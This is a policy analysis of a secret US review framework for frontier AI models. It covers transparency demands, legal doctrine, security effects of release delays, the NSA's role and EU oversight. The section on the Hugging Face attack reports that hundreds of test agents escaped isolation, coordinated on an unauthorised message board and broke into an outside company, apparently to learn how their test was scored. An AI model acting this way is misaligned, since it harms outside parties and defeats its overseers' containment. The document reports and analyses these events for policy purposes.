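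Keeping the framework secret gives an advantage to the large developers that have seen it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, writes that the White House showed it to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The advantage may be smaller than critics suggest, since the framework reportedly covers only the most capable closed models and few small companies make those. A company just below the frontier has the most to lose, because it could reach the framework's threshold within a year and until then has to learn the rules from news reports.

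State lawmakers have a similar problem. The California legislature was considering SB 813, a voluntary scheme under which outside organisations would verify the safety of AI systems. In *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, Becker (2026) told the court that legislators couldn't decide whether to match the federal framework or depart from it, because they weren't allowed to read it. They also had to worry that federal officials would claim their law conflicted with federal policy. A legislature can pass a law anyway, but companies may then face two incompatible sets of tests.

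Secrecy also keeps information from allies and researchers. Hickok expects very few foreign governments to trust the NSA, an intelligence agency, to certify AI systems for them. Publishing the criteria would let allies compare the NSA's standard with their own, though it wouldn't make the NSA a neutral judge. Allies currently can't tell whether any foreign government is among the trusted partners that get models early. Independent researchers may spend months on a risk that officials have already tested.

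Secrecy would also make favouritism very hard to detect. If officials kept one company's model for thirty days and a friendlier company's for three, outsiders wouldn't know, and the first company might not either. Protect Democracy argues that this administration has a record of using regulation to play companies off against each other and of retaliating against AI companies. In late August, a federal judge ruled that the government's attempts to punish Anthropic were unlawful and called them "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). That case was about the Pentagon dispute, so it doesn't show that anyone has skewed a model review, but it is a good reason not to rely on trust.

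Customers can also draw the wrong conclusion from the little they hear. De Mooy points out that the government could encourage companies to take part by letting them announce that their models have completed the review. A company could truthfully announce this even if the findings alarmed the reviewers, because the June order lets it release the model anyway. A company that skipped the review can avoid mentioning it.

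### The campaign for publication

Critics began asking for the framework's text as soon as the White House said it would stay private. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compares AI with banking, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation and customers need to know that their bank meets strong standards. The comparison is good, but it doesn't support publishing everything. American bank regulators publish their rules but keep their ratings of individual banks confidential, partly to avoid panic.

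De Mooy, who advises on AI policy, published her five questions on 5 August. She accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle. Her test is whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer the following:

1. What makes a model covered?
2. How long can a review last, and what happens when the time runs out?
3. Who decides which organisations get early access, and by what criteria?
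4. What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong?
5. What will the public learn, and when?

The thirty-day maximum in the June order partly answers the second question, but most of the rest remains open. Only an answer to the first question would come close to revealing material that officials have a strong reason to classify. Even there, De Mooy asks for disclosure of the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and how the NSA's director decides, but would leave technical details of the tests classified.

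On 9 September, 28 organisations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology sent President Trump a letter asking him to publish the framework. The signatories included two groups on the left, the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen, and two that favour free markets, Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute. Gold (2026) first reported the letter in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*.

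The groups accepted that the government might withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security, but they wanted the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also argued that Congress needs the full text to write its own rules for frontier AI. CBS News describes a letter from the Center for Democracy and Technology that makes the same request and is presumably the same letter. Tim Harper of the center told CBS that the public had a right to know how the government interprets the law. The White House didn't respond to CBS's repeated requests for comment.

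Ten days after Protect Democracy requested the records in August, the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The group sued, asking for the records by the end of September. The Information reports that the two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government still refused to produce key documents.

The refusal arrived on 30 October, 84 days after the request. That is fairly quick by current standards. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* notes that the government's backlog reached a record in fiscal 2025, when the Education Department took an average of 171 days to answer a simple request. But 84 days is nearly three times as long as the review period under the June order.

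The government has stronger reasons for withholding some records than others. The names of trusted partners came from companies' customer lists, which are normal business secrets. Officials could still ask the partners whether they mind being named, since Anthropic announced the main partners in Project Glasswing without apparent harm. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government listed no record of the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, although Protect Democracy had asked for them. Perhaps nobody has written such terms down, or the search missed them.

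### Secret law and fair notice

*Coming to Terms with Secret Law* (Rudesill, 2015) argues that secret law is harder to justify than secret facts. For example, a government can hide the names of its spies without hiding the rules on what spies may do. By this distinction, the framework's test items and results are mostly facts, while its threshold and procedure are closer to law. A voluntary framework doesn't fit neatly into the category of law, though, because nobody has to obey it.

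The Freedom of Information Act is meant to prevent secret law. It requires agencies to publish descriptions of their formal and informal procedures in the Federal Register. If an agency doesn't publish a rule that it should have published there, it can't use the rule against people who didn't know about it in time. These requirements don't apply to properly classified material, and the government could also argue that the framework isn't a rule. But a company left out of the briefing would have a decent argument under the Act if officials later used the framework against it.

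The government also claims that the framework is privileged under Exemption 5, which protects internal deliberations. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that this exemption covers advice given before a decision but not an agency's "working law", meaning the policy it has adopted. Officials have finished the framework and are using it, so the claim that it is deliberative looks weak, and showing the text to companies weakened it further. The exemption is much more likely to protect the unsigned draft order from May. But the government also invokes a privilege for presidential communications, and it can argue that disclosure would harm national security, a question on which judges usually defer to officials.

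Courts also require fair notice before the government punishes anyone. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the Environmental Protection Agency fined the company $25,000 for how it handled toxic chemicals. The appeals court accepted the agency's reading of its own regulations but threw out the fine, because the company couldn't have known that reading in advance. The AI framework has no fines, so this doctrine hardly matters while participation is truly voluntary. It would matter more if the Commerce Department restricted a model because its developer had skipped the review. The department would presumably reply that it was controlling a dangerous export, not punishing anyone, and a company that couldn't see the framework would have trouble proving otherwise.

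Companies have some rights even when national security is involved. In 2012, President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. Two years later, an appeals court held that Ralls should have received the unclassified evidence against it and a chance to respond, but that it had no right to the classified evidence. If courts treated an AI restriction the same way, the phone call and letter without reasons that Anthropic received in June would not have been enough.

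### Between publishing everything and publishing nothing

The government could disclose part of the process or let trusted outsiders check it in several ways. The table shows how much each would reduce the main drawbacks of secrecy if the government changed nothing else.

| Design | Developers don't know the rules | Large firms have an advantage | Allies and researchers are left guessing | Favouritism is hidden | The public can't tell if a review took place |
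|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public threshold, secret tests | Mostly solved | Partly solved | Partly solved | Remains | Remains |
| Public summary of each review | Partly solved | Partly solved | Mostly solved | Partly solved | Solved |
| Cleared outside reviewers | Remains | Remains | Partly solved | Partly solved | Partly solved, if they report publicly |
| Inspector general | Remains | Remains | Remains | Mostly solved | Remains |
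| Reports to congressional committees | Remains | Remains | Remains | Partly solved | Remains, unless part of the report is public |

A public threshold with secret tests would work much like encryption controls, which publish technical limits, or the security standard for nuclear plants, which has a public outline. For instance, the NSA could announce that a model is covered if it can take over a network with specified defences in half of its attempts. Developers could then build their own version of the test. Their results would sometimes differ from the NSA's, since results vary with luck and with how much text the model is allowed to process. Officials could reduce these differences by publishing a practice network and keeping the real ones secret.

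A public limit also helps outsiders catch cheating, as it did with Volkswagen. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions on the road and compared them with the legal limit. They could see that something was wrong without knowing how the software worked. Outside testers could check an AI model the same way once it is on sale, if they knew what it was not supposed to be able to do.

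Public summaries would help customers most. On launch day, the government could publish which version it had reviewed, when, and with what outcome. De Mooy suggests a fixed list of outcomes, ranging from "proceed" to a restriction under a named law, with a written reason for each. Technical details could follow once developers had fixed any flaws. That delay shouldn't be too long, because a summary published six months later may describe a model that most customers have stopped using.

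Redacted summaries can reveal information by what they omit. If the government published a biology result for every model except one, readers would guess that the missing result was alarming. To prevent this, the government would need to use the same headings in every summary and leave certain topics out of all of them.

Yearly totals would be safer to publish but much less useful. Suppose four companies each submit three models in a year, and reviews take an average of 20 days. One company could have waited 30 days every time while the other three waited an average of less than 17, and nobody could tell from the yearly average. Figures for each model would reveal the pattern, though three reviews per company would rarely be enough to prove bias.

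Cleared outside reviewers could read the secret material and publish an unclassified opinion. The government tried this in 1993 with Clipper, an encryption chip that had a classified algorithm and a built-in way for police to listen in. Five outside cryptographers examined the algorithm and reported that it was strong, but their report did not cover the rest of the system. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a weakness there let users get around the police access fairly easily.

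Outside reviewers of AI models could have the same trouble if officials let them check the tests but not, say, how the NSA interprets the results. They would also need enough independence to publish a conclusion the White House didn't like. That may be hard to arrange because the government grants and withdraws security clearances, and many of the best-qualified people work for the companies under review.

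An inspector general is better placed to investigate favouritism. Inspectors general work inside agencies but report to both Congress and the agency head, and they can usually see classified records and interview staff. They could compare how long each company waited and ask why officials rejected a particular customer. But an investigation usually takes months, so it would rarely help a company whose model was already delayed.

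The NSA, Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security have inspectors general, but the Executive Office of the President does not, even though it contains the office that tells companies which partners it has cleared. The existing inspectors general may not feel secure in their jobs, since Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025.

Congress could require regular reports, which the June order does not. Hickok notes that the order doesn't provide for an unclassified summary to Congress or a role for the Government Accountability Office. A committee could subpoena the framework without a new law, even if Protect Democracy lost its case, because the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act don't apply to Congress. The president might claim executive privilege, however. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November and have promised many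 subpoenas to investigate technology policy. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions, so responsibility for the reviews may be divided.

Reports to committees don't help the public much if they stay secret. For years the government collected records of most Americans' phone calls under a classified reading of the Patriot Act. Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, warned in 2011 that people would be angry when they found out how officials read the law, but he couldn't tell them more. The public learned about it from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. Two years later a federal appeals court held that the law had never allowed the programme.

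De Mooy would therefore require officials who failed to report on their reviews to notify an inspector general or Congress. If they kept failing to report, the review would expire unless Congress renewed it. The threat of expiry would have more force if the review depended on a statute, because officials could let the present framework lapse and still ask companies for early access, as they did before it existed.

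## Does delaying a release make a country safer?

A delay can make a country safer if defenders have the model during the wait and fix their software before attackers get a similar one. In 2026, defenders with early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws. But many fixes take months to reach the computers that need them, far longer than the thirty days in the June executive order.

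Trusted partners also have to wait out those thirty days, so banks and software makers can't use the model to fix anything during the review. The defenders' head start begins afterwards, and the order doesn't specify how long it lasts. Making partners wait during the review shortens the head start they could have had.

### What early access has fixed

Suppose a model can find a hidden flaw in a web server in an afternoon. If everyone gets the model on the same day, the server's maintainers and criminals can start using it to look for flaws at the same time. The criminals have the easier job, because they need only one flaw and don't have to repair anything. Giving the maintainers early access lets them search with the model before the criminals can.

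Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, was a large trial of this idea. Its clearest success was at Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. Anthropic reports that this was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, whose network carries much of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Both companies employ engineers who can repair the company's code.

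Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and published these figures on 22 May, about six weeks after the programme began.

| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws the model reported, by its own rating | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
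| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

(The 530 include some flaws that maintainers asked to see before anyone had checked them.)

Maintainers had therefore patched about 14% of the serious flaws they knew about. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found something "fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking for trust. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

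Anthropic had given three reasons for the low number. Maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw, some had probably issued patches without announcing them, and many were overloaded, with some asking the company to slow down. These reasons seem enough to explain the number, though Schneier is right that outsiders couldn't check most of the totals. The Firefox result is some evidence against his other claim, but the comparison wasn't controlled, because Mozilla searched different versions and may have put in different amounts of work.

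Developers can also use a model defensively before any partner has it. In mid-October OpenAI used an unreleased model to scan the Linux kernel and produced 948 working attacks that give an ordinary user full control of the machine. This cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,300 per attack, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). OpenAI said it was reporting the bugs to the kernel's developers, starting with the worst. During the ten-day scan, other contributors patched more than 100 further bugs of the same kind.

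### How long a repair takes to reach users

Writing a patch often takes less time than adding it to the products people use and getting it installed. According to Anthropic, maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found.

A flaw in how Linux handles new network connections shows that systems can stay vulnerable after a fix is released. A researcher at Anthropic reported the flaw, which dated back to a version released in 2016. The kernel's developers released a fix that changed four lines in mid-October, but Hackaday notes that Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the most widely used versions of Linux, were still vulnerable on 31 October. One researcher counted about 2.1 million servers that might be exposed and could already see strangers scanning for them, although nobody had reported mass attacks.

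Installing patches can take even longer. In a survey by the EU's cybersecurity agency, 45% of companies that manage other organisations' computers took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Attackers may need only days, or even minutes, to exploit a flaw once it becomes public.

Writing the patch takes two weeks, getting it into the common versions of Linux takes two more, and installing it takes three months, which adds up to about four months. This is a rough sum from separate sources, and a phone or browser that updates itself will be much faster. But it suggests that a thirty-day head start would give a slow organisation little protection.

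Finding more flaws also gives administrators more patches to install. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,000 vulnerabilities in its September update, about ten times the normal number, and more than 1,400 in October. Hackaday reports that Microsoft credits AI bug-hunting for the increase. Administrators have to test these updates before installing them, and a skilled attacker can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes. A burst of patches can therefore temporarily increase the risk for anyone who is slow to install them.

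But attackers will probably never use most of those flaws. Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000 by October, and the government's list of flaws under active attack included only 26 from Microsoft that year. An administrator who knew which flaws attackers would choose could do most of the useful patching in an afternoon.

### The government's clearinghouse

GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse that the June order told the Treasury to form with other agencies, is partly intended to help administrators choose which flaws to fix first. Companies and open-source groups send it the flaws they find. Government and industry engineers are meant to confirm the flaws, remove duplicates, decide which are most urgent and help to fix them. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, a senior official said that models such as Mythos would also be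 used to search for flaws.

The White House (2026) announced in July that the clearinghouse had begun taking in and prioritising flaws, but it gave no count of flaws received or fixed, so there is nothing to compare with Glasswing's figures. In August CISA, the government's cyber defence agency, launched software to sort incoming reports. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes the software as an addition to the agency's existing disclosure system, which still handles the cases that pass the first check.

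GOLD EAGLE can't order a company to fix anything (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). Its funding is also uncertain, because the Treasury did not specifically ask for money for it in the 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but expected the initiative to help somewhat in deciding what to patch first. Given Microsoft's numbers, that help could be quite valuable.

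Companies also have reasons to withhold information about their vulnerabilities. A bank that reports an unrepaired flaw in its systems wants to know who will read the report. American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* notes that the Treasury had promised banks it would keep their scan results private and away from regulators, which is hard to reconcile with a programme for sharing findings across government. The law that protects companies when they share such information was due to lapse on 30 September, and by November its expiry had been moved to December. A protection that Congress extends for only a few months at a time is hard for banks to plan around.

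### What the people outside the group lose

Someone has to choose which defenders get a model early, and may choose badly. In April about 40 organisations had Mythos Preview. The National Security Agency was reportedly one of them, but CISA was not, according to two sources cited in Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). CISA helps to protect banks and power plants, so most people would have made it a high priority for early access.

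Being left out matters less for shared software. If a partner fixes Linux, every Linux user can install the repair. But nobody outside a regional hospital will search the hospital's own code or notice that it has left an old server open to the internet. The June order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate" (Federal Register). These organisations rarely have staff who could use a frontier model well, so they would probably need skilled staff as much as access to the models.

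Warning only some companies early has caused trouble before. In 2014 a few companies learned early about Heartbleed, a flaw in software that protects web traffic. They advertised that they were already safe while the makers of several Linux versions were still unprepared. Early warnings also leak. Companies kept two flaws in computer chips, Meltdown and Spectre, secret for about six months, but the news came out six days ahead of schedule in January 2018. Hackaday cited both cases after a similar leak in October 2026. Warning more partners protects more people but also makes a leak more likely.

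Allies also lose access to the model, as they did when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. This can put American companies at risk too. If one buys its payroll software from a Dutch supplier, a flaw in that software threatens both companies.

A delay also costs the developer money. Anthropic projected revenue of $10.9 billion for the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026). That is about $3.6 billion every thirty days. Most of that revenue would continue during a delay because customers would keep paying for older models. If a new model would have raised sales by a tenth, a thirty-day delay would cost about $360 million. The company can afford that, but it would have less to spend on research, and some customers might switch permanently to a competitor.

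Wide access also has security benefits. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched its Claude Security tool, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. They were fixing their own code, and the flaws may have been less serious, so this figure isn't directly comparable to the 75 patches in open-source software. But while a stronger model stays restricted, many people who would use it to fix vulnerabilities have to use a weaker one.

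### How thirty days compares with the lead over open models

A delay at an American developer doesn't stop anyone else. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, AISI estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking tasks. A thirty-day delay is about a quarter of a four-month lead and a seventh of a seven-month lead.

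People who oppose delays can reasonably say that this is a lot to give up, but the fraction describes the lead in what customers can use, not the lead in what developers can build. An American company can keep training its next model while the government examines the current one. The lead in research shrinks only if the review takes staff or computers away from that work, or if lost sales leave less money for it.

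The losses also don't accumulate from one model to the next. An American company might release new models in months 0, 4 and 8, with an open-weight rival matching each one four months later. If reviews delay every American release by a month, the releases come in months 1, 5 and 9, while the rival's still come in months 4, 8 and 12. The lead falls from four months to three and stays there unless the reviews keep getting longer.

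Delaying an American release might also delay a rival's. Some developers rely on distillation from American models, and they can't start until the American model is available. In that case, a thirty-day delay would narrow the gap by less than thirty days.

The estimates are rough because they depend on the tests chosen, and because a developer can have a better model in its laboratory that no outsider has measured. CAISI's comparisons of Chinese models in 2026 suggested gaps of seven or eight months overall. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* says only that the top open models are less than a year behind.

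The lag before others match a model is perhaps more useful as a deadline for defenders. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 January and someone publishes the weights of an equally good one on 1 May. If partners get the first model at once, they have 120 days to repair their software. If the government keeps it to itself for the first 30 days, they have 90. An organisation that needs four months to install a patch will still be vulnerable on 1 May in either case.

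### What a check at release misses

The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models. On the day the White House told developers this, Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, said at a security conference that he wanted American open-source AI to become "the preferential adoption by planet Earth," according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

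Nobody can recall published weights, so a check before release matters most for open-weight models, which officials exempted. The exemption could even give a company a reason to publish the weights of a model that it would otherwise have had to discuss with the government, though few companies would give away their most valuable product to avoid a month of voluntary review.

But the government has a reasonable argument for exempting open models. If it delayed American ones, users could download Chinese ones, which it can't review before release. And as long as open models are several months behind closed ones, defenders have usually had time with a closed model that can do the same things. The exemption would become much more dangerous if an American company released an open model as good as the best closed one, because defenders would have no earlier closed model to learn from.

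A review aimed at state-of-the-art models would also miss dangerous models below the frontier. Johnson (2026), in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, reports growing concern among researchers about cheaper, more efficient models. Because criminals care about price, a model that finds simple flaws for a few cents may do more damage to small businesses than an expensive one that can defeat a well-defended bank.

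A developer can also decline the review, which the Congressional Research Service warns could leave gaps. The companies that briefed officials and sent engineers to Washington in 2026 probably needed review the least.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known AI incident of 2026 happened before any release. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a large group of AI agents, which it had meant to keep isolated from one another and from the outside world. Between 11 and 13 July, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform.

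Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company worked out only on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them.

OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their findings on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that they were acting mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, and no criminal had obtained the model.

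By then OpenAI had already paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It announced the two-week pause on 18 August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. This was also a delay, but the company imposed it on itself after the harm had happened.

A review just before release would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, because the attack arose during testing. An earlier review might not have helped either, since a government tester who gave agents the same task behind equally weak barriers could have caused the same attack. Agents in AISI's own tests also acted against real people and organisations. A longer review means more tests of powerful hacking models with their safeguards switched off, so it adds some risk unless the testers can contain the models.

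Better isolation and a faster alarm would have addressed the problem more directly than delaying the release. OpenAI needed to notice that hundreds of agents were talking to each other and attacking an outside company, and changing the release date would not have helped it do so.

### The NSA's two roles

The NSA helps decide how dangerous a model is, and it also breaks into foreign computers. A developer can decline to hand over its model, but Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute complained that the NSA judges the danger using "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026).

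The NSA has also found uses for these models. Curry reports that it first ran Mythos on its own systems and then looked for flaws in Microsoft's. By June, according to the Financial Times, it was exploring using the model for offensive operations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* adds that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to help, and that the targets could include networks in China and Iran. It isn't clear whether the NSA has used Mythos in a live operation.

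The worry is that an agency that hacks benefits from flaws nobody has fixed. If its reviewers learn that a new model can break into a common router, they could tell the manufacturer, or their colleagues could first use the flaw against foreign targets. The flaw is likely to last longer if everyone else has to wait longer for the model. There is no public evidence that the NSA has delayed a model for this reason, but outsiders would have little chance of finding out if it had.

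The US government has kept software flaws secret before. The NSA developed an attack on Windows, known as EternalBlue, and didn't tell Microsoft about the flaw it used for years. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the stolen attack. In May criminals used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and forced British hospitals to turn patients away. Many victims still had not installed the patch, almost two months after its release.

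The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. When a model finds flaws by the thousand, that rate still leaves many undisclosed. If reviewers found 10,000 and the NSA disclosed 91% of them, 900 would stay secret. The June order doesn't require reviewers to report any flaws they find while examining a model.

The government has a reason to want models quickly. Three days after the order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. It directs them to make the most advanced frontier models from several suppliers available to their staff "without delay". It also gives them 120 days to change how they buy AI, with the aim of closing the gap between what the public can use and what national security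 staff can use.

The NSA might be too lenient as well as too slow. Its reviewers could find an alarming ability in a model that their colleagues badly want, made by a company whose help they need. The White House memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to switch off a system the armed forces depend on. A developer might hesitate to object to how the NSA uses its model if the agency is about to examine its next one. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, says the memorandum pays only "lip service" to civil liberties.

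The best reply is that the NSA has the expertise. Judging whether a model could break into a well-defended network takes people who have broken into some, and CAISI has a small staff and budget. The NSA also protects the government's most sensitive networks, so it has its own reasons to want flaws repaired. The memorandum gives it a role in helping companies protect their models from theft and in writing standard tests. Restrictions can hurt the agency too. Parts of it lost access to Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

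That is a convincing reason for the NSA to help run the tests, but a weaker one for letting it decide alone what the results mean. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) relays a report from May that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department already disagreed about who should evaluate models. The order allows developers to give access subject to "use" requirements, which could forbid the NSA to use a model under review for its own operations and require it to tell software makers about flaws it finds. Nobody outside the process knows whether the framework includes either requirement.

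### When a delay helps

A delay is most useful for software like a web browser. A few companies maintain the main ones, their engineers can use the new model, and most browsers update themselves. If those companies had the model a month before the public did, they could probably fix many of the worst flaws on most people's computers. A delay helps much less with an old factory machine whose maker has gone out of business, because no one will patch it. Its owner would do better to disconnect it from the internet.

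Delaying a release can also give a developer time to improve the safeguards on a hosted model. Anthropic spent about two months on this between announcing Mythos Preview and releasing Fable 5, whose safeguards held up fairly well apart from a narrow jailbreak that Amazon found. Open-weight models mostly lose this benefit because users can remove the safeguards.

A short delay helps less with biological risks than with software flaws. A software company can repair a flaw in two weeks, which is too little time to protect the public against a new disease. A month's delay might let a developer add better filters, but it would do little to prepare hospitals.

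A useful delay also needs an end date that depends on what defenders are doing. If partners are still using the model to fix serious flaws every day, another month may be justified. If only reviewers have the model and they have finished their tests, each extra day leaves defenders less time to use it. Once anyone can download a comparable model, withholding the hosted one from the public mostly hinders people trying to fix their software.

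## How do the EU, the UK, China and US states oversee releases?

Of these governments, only China's requires a company to complete an official filing before offering a new AI service to the public, and its tests mostly check for forbidden content. The European Union lets developers release a model first, but it can withdraw the model later or, in an emergency, keep it off the market. Britain tests the models that developers choose to share. California, New York and Illinois rely on published safety plans, incident reports and audits.

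### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable or widely used enough to cause large-scale harm. Article 51 presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The 32,000 Nvidia chips that would need about three months to reach Biden's threshold would pass the EU's in about nine days. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add a model that falls below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model isn't capable enough to belong in the group.

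Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their training runs, so the notice can arrive months before a release. But the notice doesn't start a waiting period, and the Commission doesn't have to approve the release.

These duties still apply when a developer publishes a model's weights. The EU's lighter rules for open-source models don't cover models with systemic risk, according to a consultation paper from the European Commission (2024). So the EU regulates the dangerous open-weight models that the American framework reportedly leaves out.

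Under the EU's AI Act, the developer must test the model, including by attacking it, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The June order in the United States bases its threshold only on hacking.

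A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. A company that signs it writes a Safety and Security Framework describing how the company will measure risks and how much risk it will accept. For each model, the company also writes a Model Report with its test results and its reasons for thinking the remaining risk is acceptable. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and finish up to 15 working days later, so European officials may not have the full report until three weeks after release.

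Companies that don't sign the Code must explain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, how else they will comply. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The full reports stay confidential. Developers send them through a secure platform described in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, and the Code calls for public summaries only where these would help assess or reduce systemic risks.

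#### What the Commission can do to a model

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under *Article 93* of the Act, it may ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that ignores such a request can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% would be about $1.3 billion if the revenue it projected for the second quarter of 2026 continued for a full year.

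In July, the European Commission gave itself the power to order urgent interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. Under Article 5(3) of its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), these measures include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". To use this power, the Commission needs evidence of a risk of serious damage and a prima facie (first-look) finding that the developer has broken the Act.

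This emergency power is the closest the EU comes to blocking a release, but it is harder to use than it appears. The Commission must first find a breach of the Act, and a developer might follow every required step and still end up with a model that can hack into hospitals. The Commission could perhaps argue that the developer hadn't reduced the risk enough. It would also have to know about the danger in time, which is difficult if the Model Report arrives on launch day.

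The same regulation gives European testers better access than anyone is known to have under the American framework. The Commission can demand access to the weights, the source code and the servers that host the model, and can require as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging during the tests so that it can't keep a record of the test questions.

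Developers get some protection too. Before the Commission can fine a company, it must give the company its preliminary findings and at least 21 days to reply. The company can see the documents mentioned in those findings, with business secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can usually see the rest of the file under a confidentiality agreement. By comparison, Anthropic got 90 minutes and a letter without reasons in June. That comparison is a little unfair because the EU's emergency power might also be used at short notice, but the Commission would still need to point to a probable breach of a published law.

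#### What has happened so far

Before August, the Commission had to rely on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but Anthropic had not provided access to Mythos after four or five meetings. UK AISI, which has no legal powers over developers, had already tested Mythos by then. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said access would become mandatory where necessary once the new powers took effect, according to Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe.

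The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents some of the developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. That can't be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August.

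In some of the requests, the AI Office asked developers of the most advanced models about safety, security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data. Under Article 101 of the Act, a developer of a general-purpose model can be fined for ignoring such a request or giving a misleading answer, even though the title the AI Office used, "Simple request for information", makes the requests sound optional.

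In the autumn the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about the incidents in which their models attacked outside organisations. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. There is no public sign yet that the Commission has tested a model under its new powers, withdrawn one or fined anyone.

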